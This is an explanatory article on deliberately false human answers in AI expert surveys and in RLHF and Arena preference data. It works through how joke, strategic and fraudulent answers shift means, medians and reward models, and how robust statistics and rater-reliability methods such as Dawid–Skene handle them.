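# Deliberately False Answers in Surveys of AI Experts and in Human Feedback Data

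## False answers and the data they enter

Researchers and companies in artificial intelligence (AI) survey AI experts about when they expect machines to reach various abilities and how dangerous they think those machines will be. They also ask people to judge AI-written text, and use the judgements to train and rank AI models. In both cases, some answers may be deliberately false, meaning that the respondent knows the answer does not reflect their belief, preference or circumstances.

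In 2023 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% among the 1,321 people who answered one version of the question. Suppose that thirteen of them, about 1%, typed 100 as a joke. Those answers would have raised the mean by roughly 0.8 percentage points, but the median would very probably have been 5% without them too. An analyst could not tell from the data which answers of 100 were jokes and which were sincere.

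### Why someone types 100

People who answer falsely for amusement are called mischievous respondents, a term from research on teenagers. *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders* (Robinson-Cimpian, 2014) applied it to young people who give extreme, and potentially untruthful, answers to several questions. The University of Illinois College of Education's *Professor Robinson-Cimpian's study suggests 'mischievous responders' can skew data, public policy* (2014) instead defined them as people who intentionally give inaccurate answers on anonymous surveys. Researchers can see extreme answers in the data but not intent, so a search for extreme answers will also turn up honest people with unusual views.

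A strategic answer is a false answer given to move the published result, or the trained model, in a direction the respondent wants. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% might answer 100% in the hope of stricter laws, or 0% for fear of a panic. Worries about reputation can also tempt people to answer falsely. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling uneasy during a 2020 survey of researchers who work on AI alignment and long-term strategy. The commenter wanted to answer 65% where they expected respected colleagues to answer 10%, and feared making themselves or their community look weird. They gave their true numbers anyway, but others might not have.

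Fraudulent respondents, who may be people or programs, invent answers to collect the payment and often misstate who they are. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether they answer 7 or 100.

Wrong answers that come from carelessness or misreading are not deliberately false, because the respondent does not mean to deceive anyone. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked how much AI progress the past decade would have lost if only half as much of some input, such as funding or researchers' effort, had been available. They received many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that people had misunderstood the question.

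Some people hold extreme views sincerely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun regards it as effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). An analyst who discarded every answer near the ends of the scale would discard both of these views. A whole group can also give high answers without anyone lying. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and their mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports the result, lists the self-selected audience among the likely reasons.

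People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research in which respondents made up views on the spot, often to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Expert surveys are open to the same problem. When AI Impacts asked its respondents how much they had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% picked the top option, "A great deal". In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace reports that people who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave the same 5% median for extinction as the whole group. She takes this as evidence that the median was not the result of worried researchers volunteering in large numbers, which seems right. But the matching median doesn't show how many of those answers were considered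 estimates and how many were just convenient small numbers.

All of these people can enter the same 100, and the answer box doesn't record their reasons. Deleting that 100 brings the estimate closer to what experts believe if it was a joke, but moves it further away if it was Yampolskiy's answer.

### How expert surveys collect and pool answers

The survey in the example belongs to a series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents for 2016, 738 for 2022, 2,778 for 2023 and 1,580 for 2024. For the 2023 round, the team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 15% of those with a working address took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people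 would not accept or decline because of their views on risk. Each email contained a private link and offered $50 or an equivalent donation. The money gives fraudsters a reason to take part, but the private link makes it hard for uninvited people to do so.

Deciding who counts as an expert takes work even when everyone is honest. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that, for the 2024 round, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. The team removed almost a quarter of the replies because they came from people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580.

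Respondents give probabilities, estimate future years, or rate things on a scale, such as how much concern a scenario deserves. To keep the survey short, the software gives most questions to only a random subset of respondents. It also varies the wording of some questions between respondents. In 2023 each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question, all about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version specified that humans would be unable to control the systems, and another specified the next 100 years.

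For a single probability, the team pools the answers by reporting their mean and median. The mean (16.2%) is much higher than the median (5%) because of a tail of high answers, and jokes of this sort would also fall in that tail.

Dates take more steps. Half of the respondents state in how many years an event will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half state the probability that it will have happened within fixed periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way each person supplies three points. The analysts fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve often used for waiting times, through the three points, and so obtain for person *i* a function F_i(t), the probability that the event has happened by time t. They then average over all n people:

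F(t) = (F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)) / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, it was 2047. Each person's F_i(t) lies between 0 and 1, so no one respondent can move the average F(t) far, even by answering "never". Honest answers moved the date a lot, depending on how the team asked the question. The 50% date was 17 years away for respondents given fixed probabilities and 34 years away for those given fixed periods. If joke answers shifted the date by a few months, that would be small compared with this 17-year gap.

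Before analysing the data, Grace and colleagues removed answers in which 196 participants gave lower probabilities for later deadlines, since the chance that an event has happened by a given date can't fall as the date moves later. Where someone had typed 2033 instead of a number of years, they changed it to 10. These checks catch mistakes, but they don't catch someone who types 100 as a joke, because 100 is a valid answer.

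Other projects question a smaller group repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring (the pull of a number someone has just seen) among the limits of expert surveys. It describes the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) as an attempt to reduce some of these problems by returning to the same experts. Analysts can also compare each panel member's answers with their earlier ones, which would make a sudden joke stand out.

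In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they read their peers' reasoning and may revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes one where 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, rating severity from one to five. A false answer in such a study could distort the average and also lead honest participants to revise their own answers.

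### How preferences become scores

The other kind of data is pairwise preferences, in which a person reads two AI answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use these choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. They collect comparisons, usually from paid raters, and train a separate reward model to give any answer a score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices. They then adjust the language model until its answers get high scores. The raters' choices therefore affect the language model indirectly, through the reward model, which generalises from the pairs that people judged to answers that nobody judged. It may generalise from a false choice as readily as from a true one.

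Pairwise preferences also produce public rankings, and the best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. University researchers launched it in May 2023, and by 2025 it had gathered over 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Anyone can take part for free. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. The visitor writes a prompt and receives two answers, labelled "Model A" and "Model B", from models the platform has chosen. The visitor may continue the conversation and then presses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so it is hard to vote for a favourite unless the visitor can recognise a model from its style.

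The reasons for giving false answers differ between these settings. Paid raters earn money by finishing tasks, which gives them a reason to rush or make up answers. Arena visitors are unpaid, but the site is open to people who answer as a joke and to anyone with a stake in a model's rank.

To turn choices into scores, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons from 1952, and most reward models rest on the same formula. It gives each competitor a score. If A has score a and B has score b, then

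P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and A should win 1/1.37, or about 73%, of the votes. If the scores are equal, each should win half. In practice, the analyst has the votes and must estimate the scores. If A won 73 of 100 votes, the best estimate of a − b is ln(73/27), or about 1. With many models, the analyst finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

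A leaderboard needs one score per AI model, but a reward model has to compute a score from the text of each prompt and answer. It is trained to reduce its loss on each pair of answers, which is −ln of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If it gave A a probability of 0.73 and the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes on the gap between the two scores about 2.7 times as hard, in the opposite direction. The stronger push is sensible when the reward model was wrong and the rater was right, but a lie that contradicts the reward model's prediction gets the same stronger push.

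### The contamination share

The contamination share of a dataset, written ε (epsilon), is the fraction of its answers that are false. If H is the distribution of honest answers and G the distribution of false ones, the analyst sees only the mixture (1 − ε)H + εG. In the example of the thirteen jokers, ε is about 0.01 and G assigns all its probability to 100.

The share ε is calculated over answers rather than people. Someone who receives a single private survey link can falsify only one questionnaire, but a rater may label thousands of pairs and an Arena visitor may vote repeatedly, so a few people can produce a large ε in preference data.

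Research on false answers addresses three questions: how many there are, how far they move the estimate, and whether anyone can find them. Few studies can settle all three. An experimenter who reverses 5% of the labels in a training set knows the share of false labels, ε, exactly and can measure the harm, but learns nothing about how common such labels are in ordinary data. A survey team that catches some joke respondents has only a lower limit for ε, because it cannot count those it missed. The questions are also linked, since false answers that resemble honest ones are the hardest to find but tend to shift an average less than a row of 100s does.

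Beliefs and preferences are hard to verify because they usually have no outside record. An interviewer can look to see whether a student has an artificial limb, but can only ask again when a researcher claims to be certain that AI will end humanity. Following up may also be impractical or unsafe. WLRN, a public radio station, gave the example of a teenager who reports being gay, since a researcher cannot very well ask the family to confirm it. Anonymity creates a similar constraint in surveys of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues told recipients that they would anonymise the results, and such a promise encourages candour but makes it awkward to question someone later about an odd reply.

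Events can show whether a forecast was accurate, but not whether it was honest. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, respondents predicted how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. Such a forecast can be checked within months, but a sincere forecaster can be badly wrong, and a strategic one can exaggerate in the direction that events then take. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked in time for the result to be useful.

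With preferences, researchers can at least test consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues propose that a genuine preference should stay the same when the person sees the item again later or in equivalent wording. These checks can identify people who answer at random or improvise, but they are much weaker against someone who lies according to a plan. A rater who can recognise one company's model and favours it every time will look more consistent than an honest rater who is torn between two good answers.

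## How far false answers can move a survey estimate in theory

An analyst can work out how far false answers could move an estimate without knowing which answers are false. The usual tool is Huber's ε-contamination model, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964 and Loh (2023) presents in *Robust statistics*. It treats the answers as a mixture (1 − ε)H + εG, where H is the distribution of honest answers, G is the distribution of false ones, and ε is the share that are false. The model assumes nothing about G, so the analyst looks for the G that moves a given summary statistic furthest from its value under H. Most real false answers will move it less, because the answers of people who lie for different reasons partly cancel out. But for a question about extinction, the worst case is easy to produce, since it only requires everyone who lies to type 100.

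### Means, medians and shares

Suppose nineteen people honestly answer 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their mean is 9 and their median is 5. A twentieth person types 100 as a joke, so the share of false answers, ε, is 5%.

If the honest answers have mean μ and the false ones have mean g, the mean of the mixture is (1 − ε)μ + εg. Since g can't exceed 100, the highest mean that false answers can produce is

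(1 − ε)μ + 100ε = 0.95 × 9 + 5 = 13.55

If the joker had typed 0 instead, the mean would have been 8.55. An answer of 100 raises the mean by 4.55 points, while an answer of 0 lowers it by only 0.45. Because the honest answers here lie near the bottom of the scale, someone who wants to exaggerate the risk can move the mean about ten times as far as someone who wants to play it down.

The median depends only on the order of the answers. If every false answer lies above the median, the honest answers below it make up half of the whole dataset, or 0.5/(1 − ε) of the honest answers. If every false answer lies below the median, the honest answers below it make up (0.5 − ε)/(1 − ε) of the honest answers. With ε at 5%, the reported median must lie between the 47.4th and 52.6th percentiles of the honest answers, however absurd the false ones are.

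The distance between those two percentiles depends on how the answers cluster. Four of the nineteen honest people answered 5, and both percentiles fall within that cluster, so the median stays at 5. People like round numbers, which often keeps a survey median from moving. But in a divided group, a few false answers can move the median much further than the mean. Suppose that 51% of a large honest group answer 1 and the other 49% answer 20. If 5% of all answers are jokes of 100, the median rises from 1 to 20, while the mean rises only from 10.3 to 14.8.

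The pooled date in the AI Impacts surveys is the year in which an average probability curve reaches 50%, so it behaves like a median. If 5% of respondents falsely answer "never", the average curve for the honest respondents has to reach 52.6% before the pooled curve reaches 50%. This delays the pooled date by about 2.6 years if the honest curve rises by one percentage point a year, and by more if it rises more slowly.

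Some reports give the share of respondents at or above a threshold, such as those who put the risk at 10% or more. If the share among honest respondents is s, the reported share lies between (1 − ε)s and (1 − ε)s + ε, so false answers cannot move it by more than ε. Seven of the nineteen honest people (36.8%) answered 10 or more, and the one joke answer raises the share to eight of twenty (40%). A false answer of 100 has the same effect on this share as a false answer of 10, since both count once.

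### Trimming, winsorising and pooling odds

A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share α of the answers at each end and averages the rest. If the analyst drops the two lowest and two highest of the twenty answers, which removes the joke and the honest answer of 50, the trimmed mean is 7.6. The same rule applied to the nineteen honest answers alone would give 6.4. The joke raises the trimmed mean even though the analyst drops it, because it is one of the two highest answers and so keeps the honest answer of 25 from being dropped.

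Suppose a large sample has a share ε of false answers, all of them 100, and the analyst trims a share α from each end. If ε is no more than α, the trimmed mean averages the honest answers between their α/(1 − ε) and (1 − α)/(1 − ε) percentiles. With α at 10% and ε at 5%, these are the 10.5th and 94.7th percentiles, instead of the 10th and 90th with no false answers. If ε exceeds α, some false answers remain after trimming. For example, if ε is 15% and α is 10%, one in sixteen of the remaining answers is false.

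A winsorised mean keeps every respondent but replaces the extreme answers with the nearest unaltered value. The 50 and the 100 both become 25, and the two zeros become 1. An answer of 100 still counts as a high estimate, which seems fairer to sincere pessimists than deleting it. The joke answer raises the winsorised mean from 7.3 to 8.7.

Forecasters sometimes pool odds instead of probabilities. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so 10% has odds of 1 to 9. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. This is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of two forecasters who answer 0.1% and 50%. The geometric mean of odds is about 3%, whereas the ordinary mean is about 25%. The method is attractive because it gives the same result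 whether the forecasters each update on new evidence before the analyst pools their answers or the analyst pools first and then updates.

This method is seriously vulnerable to false answers because an answer of 0% has odds of zero, and a single one makes the whole product zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect of logarithmic pooling, and notes that no single member can veto an outcome under an ordinary average. Similarly, an answer of 100% has infinite odds and sends the product to infinity. The two honest zeros among the twenty answers already force the pool to 0, and adding the joke answer of 100 leaves it undefined, because zero times infinity has no value.

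Analysts avoid this by capping the answers. If they treat 0 as 1% and 100 as 99%, the pooled estimate is 4.9% without the joke answer and 7.0% with it. With caps at 0.01% and 99.99%, it is 3.1% without the joke answer and 5.6% with it. In this example, the choice of cap changes the estimate almost as much as the joke answer does.

| Summary | 19 honest answers | With a false 100 | With a false 0 |
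|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.0 | 13.6 | 8.6 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean after trimming two at each end | 6.4 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Mean after winsorising two at each end | 7.3 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Share answering 10 or more | 36.8% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds, capped at 1% and 99% | 4.9 | 7.0 | 4.5 |

### Breakdown points

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of bad answers that can make it arbitrarily wrong. It makes most sense for answers without an upper limit, such as a number of years. If nineteen people give an average of 30 years and a twentieth types one million as a joke, the mean is about 50,000 years. One bad answer can move the mean arbitrarily far however many good ones there are, so in *Robust statistics* Loh gives the mean a breakdown point of 0. A mean that trims or winsorises a share α at each end has a breakdown point of α.

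The median's breakdown point is one half. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) shows that no estimator of a typical value can have a higher one, provided that adding the same amount to every answer adds that amount to the estimate. The idea of the proof is that half the respondents could copy the other half's answers and add a thousand years to each. The data would then contain two groups of the same size and shape, and an analyst could not tell from the numbers which was honest. The condition is needed to exclude estimators that ignore the answers, such as always reporting 5%. False answers cannot move a constant, so its breakdown point is 1, as *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) points out.

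Probabilities are different because no answer can lie outside 0 to 100, and an average of them can't be arbitrarily wrong. One adaptation is to ask what share of false answers can push the summary to an end of the scale. If no honest answer is exactly 0 or 100, the results are odd:

| Summary | Breakdown point for years | Share of false answers that can push a probability summary to 0 or 100 |
|---|---|---|
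| Mean | 0 | 100% |
| Mean with 10% trimmed or winsorised at each end | 10% | 90% |
| Median | 50% | 50% |
| Share above a threshold | Does not apply | 100% |
| Geometric mean of odds, without caps | Does not apply | One answer |

On a bounded scale, the mean looks safest and the median fairly weak. This ranking is technically correct but not very useful, because a survey of extinction risk would be worthless long before false answers pushed its mean to 100%.

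*The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) offers a more useful measure, the share of answers that someone would have to change to move an estimate by a set amount. Moving the mean of the nineteen honest answers by 5 points takes one change, because turning a 0 into 100 raises it by 5.3. Moving the median by 5 points, to 10, takes three changes, because ten answers have to be 10 or more and only seven are. The threshold breakdown points are therefore 1/19 and 3/19. They depend on the data, so an analyst has to calculate them for each question. Ke and Avella Medina extend the method to hypothesis tests, where it gives the number of altered answers that would make a significant result insignificant, or the reverse.

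### Rare traits and small groups

A share of false answers too small to matter for a whole survey can badly distort the results for a small group within it. Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey. Ten of them work for an AI regulator, and another twenty, or 2% of respondents, falsely say they do. Two thirds of the thirty apparent regulators are then false. In general, if a share t of respondents truthfully claim a trait and a share f falsely claim it, then f/(t + f) of the claims are false. If half of the respondents truthfully claimed the trait, the same 2% of false claims would make up less than 4% of the group.

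False denials don't offset these false claims. If 2% of each group misstated their job, about twenty of the 990 non-regulators would claim to be regulators, while on average 0.2 of the ten real regulators would deny being one.

Any statistic the analyst then calculates for the group mostly reflects the pretenders' answers. If the ten real regulators put the risk of extinction at 10% on average and the twenty pretenders all answer 100%, the mean for the apparent regulators is 70%. The median is even higher, at 100%, because pretenders make up 67% of the group, which is above the median's breakdown point. The survey would seem to show that regulators consider extinction very likely, yet the same twenty people would move the mean of the full sample by less than two percentage points.

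*Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) examines what an analyst can conclude from a dataset when they know only an upper limit on the share of erroneous answers. If the observed share with a trait is Q, the data no longer give both a useful lower limit and a useful upper limit on the true share once the permitted error share reaches the smaller of Q and 1 − Q. When 3% of respondents claim a trait, an error share of 3% is enough for every claim to be false, so the trait may not exist.

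### Why more respondents do not help

Larger samples reduce random error but leave ε unchanged if each new respondent is as likely to lie as the earlier ones. Suppose a large population gives the same mix of answers as the twenty people, with an honest mean of 9 and 5% of answers being jokes of 100. A survey of 40 people would typically produce a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 21, which contains the honest mean. With 4,000 people, the interval would run from about 12.8 to 14.3 and exclude the honest mean.

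The median has the same problem on a smaller scale. In a result that *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) restates for bell-shaped honest data, the median's squared error is at most of the order of

σ²(1/n + ε²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the honest answers and ε is below one fifth. More respondents shrink 1/n but not ε². Leaving constants aside, the two terms are equal when n = 1/ε², which is 400 people if ε is 5% and 10,000 if it is 1%. Beyond that point the money would be better spent on reducing false answers than on recruiting more people.

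*On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) illustrates this with simulations. In one contaminated setting, the median's bias was 0.315, 0.317 and 0.318 as the samples grew and the bad values moved further out, while the mean's bias rose from 0.57 to 0.78. The median was less biased than the mean, but it did not get closer to the right value as the samples grew.

A larger sample reduces the effect of false answers if the number of liars is fixed. Ten friends who agree to answer "100" make up 10% of a survey of 100 people but only 0.1% of a survey of 10,000. The number of joke answers from ordinary respondents presumably grows with the sample, whereas the number from a small campaign may not.

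### What a robust estimate costs

There is a good theoretical case for reporting medians in surveys, but the median can be far from the mean even when everyone answers honestly. Huber showed in 1964 that the median has the smallest worst-case bias among estimators that move along with the data, as *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) recounts. Loh's version of the argument assumes that honest answers are spread symmetrically around a centre, so that the mean and median coincide. Answers about extinction have a long upper tail, which separates the two. In the example, the honest answers have a mean of 9, a median of 5 and a trimmed mean of 6.4. A reader who wants the mean, perhaps to weigh expected losses, would be off by 4 points after switching to the median, even if nobody had lied. At this level of contamination, that error is nearly as large as the 4.55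 points by which the joke moved the mean.

Robust estimators can also be less precise. When honest answers follow a bell curve, the formulas in Loh's slides give the median a variance about 1.57 times that of the mean in large samples, so the median needs about 57% more respondents to reach the same precision. When answers include many extreme values, the median can be more precise than the mean.

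Huber's own proposal was a compromise between the mean and the median. Roughly, an answer's influence on the estimate grows in proportion to its distance from the centre up to a distance k, then stays constant. The estimate approaches the mean as k grows and the median as k shrinks. Huber chose k to minimise the worst-case variance, but assumed that bad values fall symmetrically on both sides. If most people answer below 10 and jokers answer 100, the bad values all fall on one side and cause bias as well as variance. Jaeckel's *Robust Estimates of Location* (1971) took up this one-sided case. In Jaeckel's model, the bias of Huber-type estimators tends to zero as the sample grows, but only because the asymmetry of the contamination shrinks too. That result may not carry over to surveys, because nothing suggests that jokers become rarer as more people are invited.

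A major drawback of summaries that resist outliers is that they also reduce the influence of sincere experts with unusual views. Trimming removes people like Yampolskiy and LeCun along with people who answered as a joke. A median counts them, but only as one person above the middle and one below. If a few experts know something the others don't, these summaries will give their answers little weight.

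An analyst could instead delete suspicious answers and then take an ordinary mean, but Loh warns that several outliers can mask one another so that a test rejects none of them. Suppose the analyst deletes any answer more than three standard deviations from the mean. If one joke answer of 100 is added to the nineteen honest answers, it is 3.8 standard deviations from the mean and the rule removes it. With three such jokes, the mean rises to 21 and the standard deviation to 33. Each joke is then only 2.4 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule removes none of them.

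A more robust rule measures distance from the median in units of the median absolute deviation, which is the median of everyone's distance from the median. It resists masking but can fail when many people give the same answer. Davies and Gather show this with eleven measurements, five of which are 1.3. Changing a single 1.0 to 1.3 makes six measurements identical, and the median absolute deviation drops to zero, so every other value counts as infinitely far from the median. In a survey where more than half of the respondents answered 5%, the rule would likewise flag everyone else as an outlier.

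### Reporting a range

The worst-case formulas start from honest answers and describe what an analyst might observe. In practice, analysts see a mixture of honest and false answers and want to know about the honest part. To infer it, Horowitz and Manski assume an upper limit on ε and find every distribution of honest answers that could have produced the data. They distinguish two cases.

In what they call contaminated sampling, whether someone gives a false answer has nothing to do with what they would honestly have said. This seems reasonable for people who joke at random. The lowest possible honest mean is then the mean after deleting a share ε of the answers from the top, and the highest is the mean after deleting the same share from the bottom. The median works in the same way. For an observed share Q above a threshold, the limits are (Q − ε)/(1 − ε) and Q/(1 − ε), cut off at 0 and 1.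 For the twenty answers, including the joke, this gives:

| Assumed maximum ε | Honest mean | Honest median | Honest share answering 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6 | 5 | 40% |
| 5% | 9.0 to 14.3 | 5 | 37% to 42% |
| 10% | 6.7 to 15.1 | 5 | 33% to 44% |
| 20% | 4.8 to 16.8 | 4 to 7.5 | 25% to 50% |

These limits cover only the effect of false answers, so with just twenty respondents the analyst would also have to add random sampling error. Still, the limits are often tighter than the breakdown points suggest. Before a survey, a single answer could change an average number of years by any amount. Once the answers are in, the analyst knows the largest one, and deleting answers from either end leaves a finite average.

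In corrupted sampling, people's honest opinions may affect whether they lie, which fits strategic answers better. If people who honestly think the risk is 20% write 100, deleting their answers removes the worried people from the sample along with their exaggerations. The analyst then has to allow for any honest answer those people might have given. With ε at 5%, the mean could be as low as 8.6, if the person who typed 100 honestly believed 0, or as high as 18.6, if one of the zeros was a lie by someone who believed 100.

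Horowitz and Manski apply both cases to 1989 household incomes from a large official US survey. The doubtful values were figures that the Census Bureau had filled in for people who gave no complete answer, which affected at most 12.1% of households. In the published figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000. The true share could be anywhere from 44.8% to 58.6% under contaminated sampling, and from 39.4% to 63.6% under corrupted sampling. Both ranges include 50%, so it is unclear from the data whether most households were below $30,000.

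Someone has to choose ε, and Horowitz and Manski argue that reporting a median instead also relies on an assumption about ε, whether or not the analyst states it, because without a limit on ε nobody can say how biased the median is. I think this is the right answer for publication, though it leaves the choice of ε open. They cite a textbook estimate that 1% to 10% of routine data consists of gross errors, but that range covers all kinds of mistakes, so it is only a rough starting point for lies.

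An analyst who doesn't want to assume a value for ε can instead report the value at which a conclusion stops being certain. For the twenty answers under contaminated sampling, the honest mean is certain to be above 10% only if ε is below 3.9%. The honest median is certain to be at least 5% for any ε below 20%. Readers can compare these thresholds with their own guess about how many respondents were joking.

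## Methods for combining raters whose honesty is unknown

A single survey answer reveals little about the person who gave it, so robust averages treat all respondents alike. But people who rate AI answers usually judge many items, and several people may judge the same item. An analyst can then estimate how reliable each rater is without knowing the right answer to any item.

### Learning reliability from agreement

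Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl compare the same 10,000 pairs of AI answers. Answer A is better in half the pairs, and answer B is better in the rest. Ann picks the better answer 90% of the time and Ben 60%. Carl can usually tell which answer is better but reports the other one, so his reports are right only 10% of the time. If they err independently, Ann and Ben agree on 58% of the pairs, Ann and Carl on 18%, and Ben and Carl on 42%.

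The analyst sees only these agreement rates, but they are almost enough. Let c be twice a rater's accuracy minus 1, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin. Twice the agreement rate of two raters, minus 1, equals the product of their c values. For Ann this gives

c² = 0.16 × (−0.64) / (−0.16) = 0.64

so c is 0.8 or −0.8, and Ann is right either 90% or 10% of the time. The agreement rates fit both possibilities equally well, because if Ann were right 10% of the time, Ben 40% and Carl 90%, every rate would be the same. To choose between them, the analyst must assume that the majority is right more often than not, or know the true answer to a few items.

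Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a general method, which they developed for errors in patient records. It copes with many raters and with more than two possible answers. The usual version runs as follows:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as its provisional true answer.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with the provisional ones.
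3. Use the error rates to calculate how probable each possible answer is for each item.
4. Re-estimate the error rates from these probabilities, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

For Ann, Ben and Carl, the estimated accuracies change like this, if the analyst assumes that each rater is equally accurate whichever answer is better:

| Stage | Ann | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the majority vote | 67% | 91% | 51% |
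| After 5 rounds | 69% | 82% | 31% |
| After 10 rounds | 90% | 61% | 10% |
| Truth | 90% | 60% | 10% |

Ben looks best at first because Ann and Carl nearly always disagree, so he casts the deciding vote. Later rounds correct this. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", but it guarantees only error rates that fit the data well. If most votes had been wrong at the start, it could have settled on the opposite solution, with Carl as the honest expert.

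Step 3 is a weighted vote. When the two answers are equally likely beforehand, a rater with accuracy p gets the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.20 for Ann, 0.41 for Ben and −2.20 for Carl. Suppose Ann picks A while Ben and Carl pick B. Ann's vote adds 2.20 to A's total, Ben's subtracts 0.41, and Carl's adds another 2.20 because his weight is negative. The total is 3.99, or odds of 54 to 1, so there is about a 98% probability that A is better, even though the majority chose B.

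Over all the pairs, the majority vote is right 58% of the time and the weighted vote 92%. If the analyst deleted Carl's ratings, the weighted vote would always match Ann's rating and be right 90% of the time. Keeping a consistent liar's ratings therefore makes the weighted vote slightly more accurate, as long as the analyst knows about the lying.

### Random answerers and consistent liars

A rater who tosses a coin has an accuracy of 50% and a weight of 0. But a rater can be just as uninformative and still have high accuracy. If A is better in 80% of pairs, someone who always picks A without reading is right 80% of the time. The full Dawid–Skene model avoids this problem by estimating each rater's error rates separately for each true answer. The documentation for Toloka's implementation, *DawidSkene*, describes the result as an error matrix for each worker, which contains the probability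 of every response given every true label.

Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, turned these error rates into a score for ranking raters. Let a be the probability that a rater picks A when A is better, and b the probability that they pick B when B is better. The score is

(a + b − 1)²

The score is 0 for a coin-tosser and for someone who always picks A, because neither one's choices depend on which answer is better. Ann scores 0.64, Ben 0.04 and Carl 0.64. Squaring removes the sign, so the score measures how much information a rater's answers contain after any correction for lying.

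Raykar and Yu simulated 500 items and 30 raters, of whom ten were good, ten answered randomly and ten tended to reverse the right answer. Their score ranked all the random answerers at the bottom, whereas a ranking by accuracy put the reversers there. In a real dataset, where 39 people said whether a photograph showed an indigo bunting or a blue grosbeak, they found one reverser, who came last by accuracy but in the middle by score. That person may simply have mixed up the birds' names. The method would correct a deliberate liar's answers in the same way, so it can repair labels without establishing intent.

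### Where the estimates go wrong

A rater who wants to distort a result will probably answer most items honestly and lie only on those that matter to them. Suppose a rater judges 950 ordinary pairs with 90% accuracy, then reverses their judgement on 50 pairs that involve one company's model. Their overall accuracy is 86%, which gives them a weight of 1.82. The right weight for those 50 pairs would be −2.20, so the rater's honest answers increase the influence of their false ones. An analyst could estimate separate error rates for each company's models, but would need many more ratings and would have to guess which split mattered. Raters' behaviour can also change without any plan. In a dataset of Irish economic news that Raykar and Yu used, the organisers believed that one annotator had changed his labelling strategy at least once.

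Collusion is a more basic problem, because the Dawid–Skene model assumes that raters err independently. If three of seven raters are honest and the other four copy their answers from a shared random list, the four form a majority on every item, so the first provisional answers match the list. The colluders then appear to be right 100% of the time and the honest raters about 50%. The honest raters therefore get roughly zero weight, and further rounds don't change this.

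The method also needs many ratings from each person. One of Raykar and Yu's datasets had 76 annotators, many of whom had labelled only ten items. If 76 people each labelled ten items by tossing a coin, about four would be expected to get at least eight right. To allow for this, Raykar and Yu calculated a 95% confidence interval for each person's score and ranked people by its lower end. This makes it less likely that people will be trusted because of a few lucky guesses, but it also places honest newcomers near the bottom.

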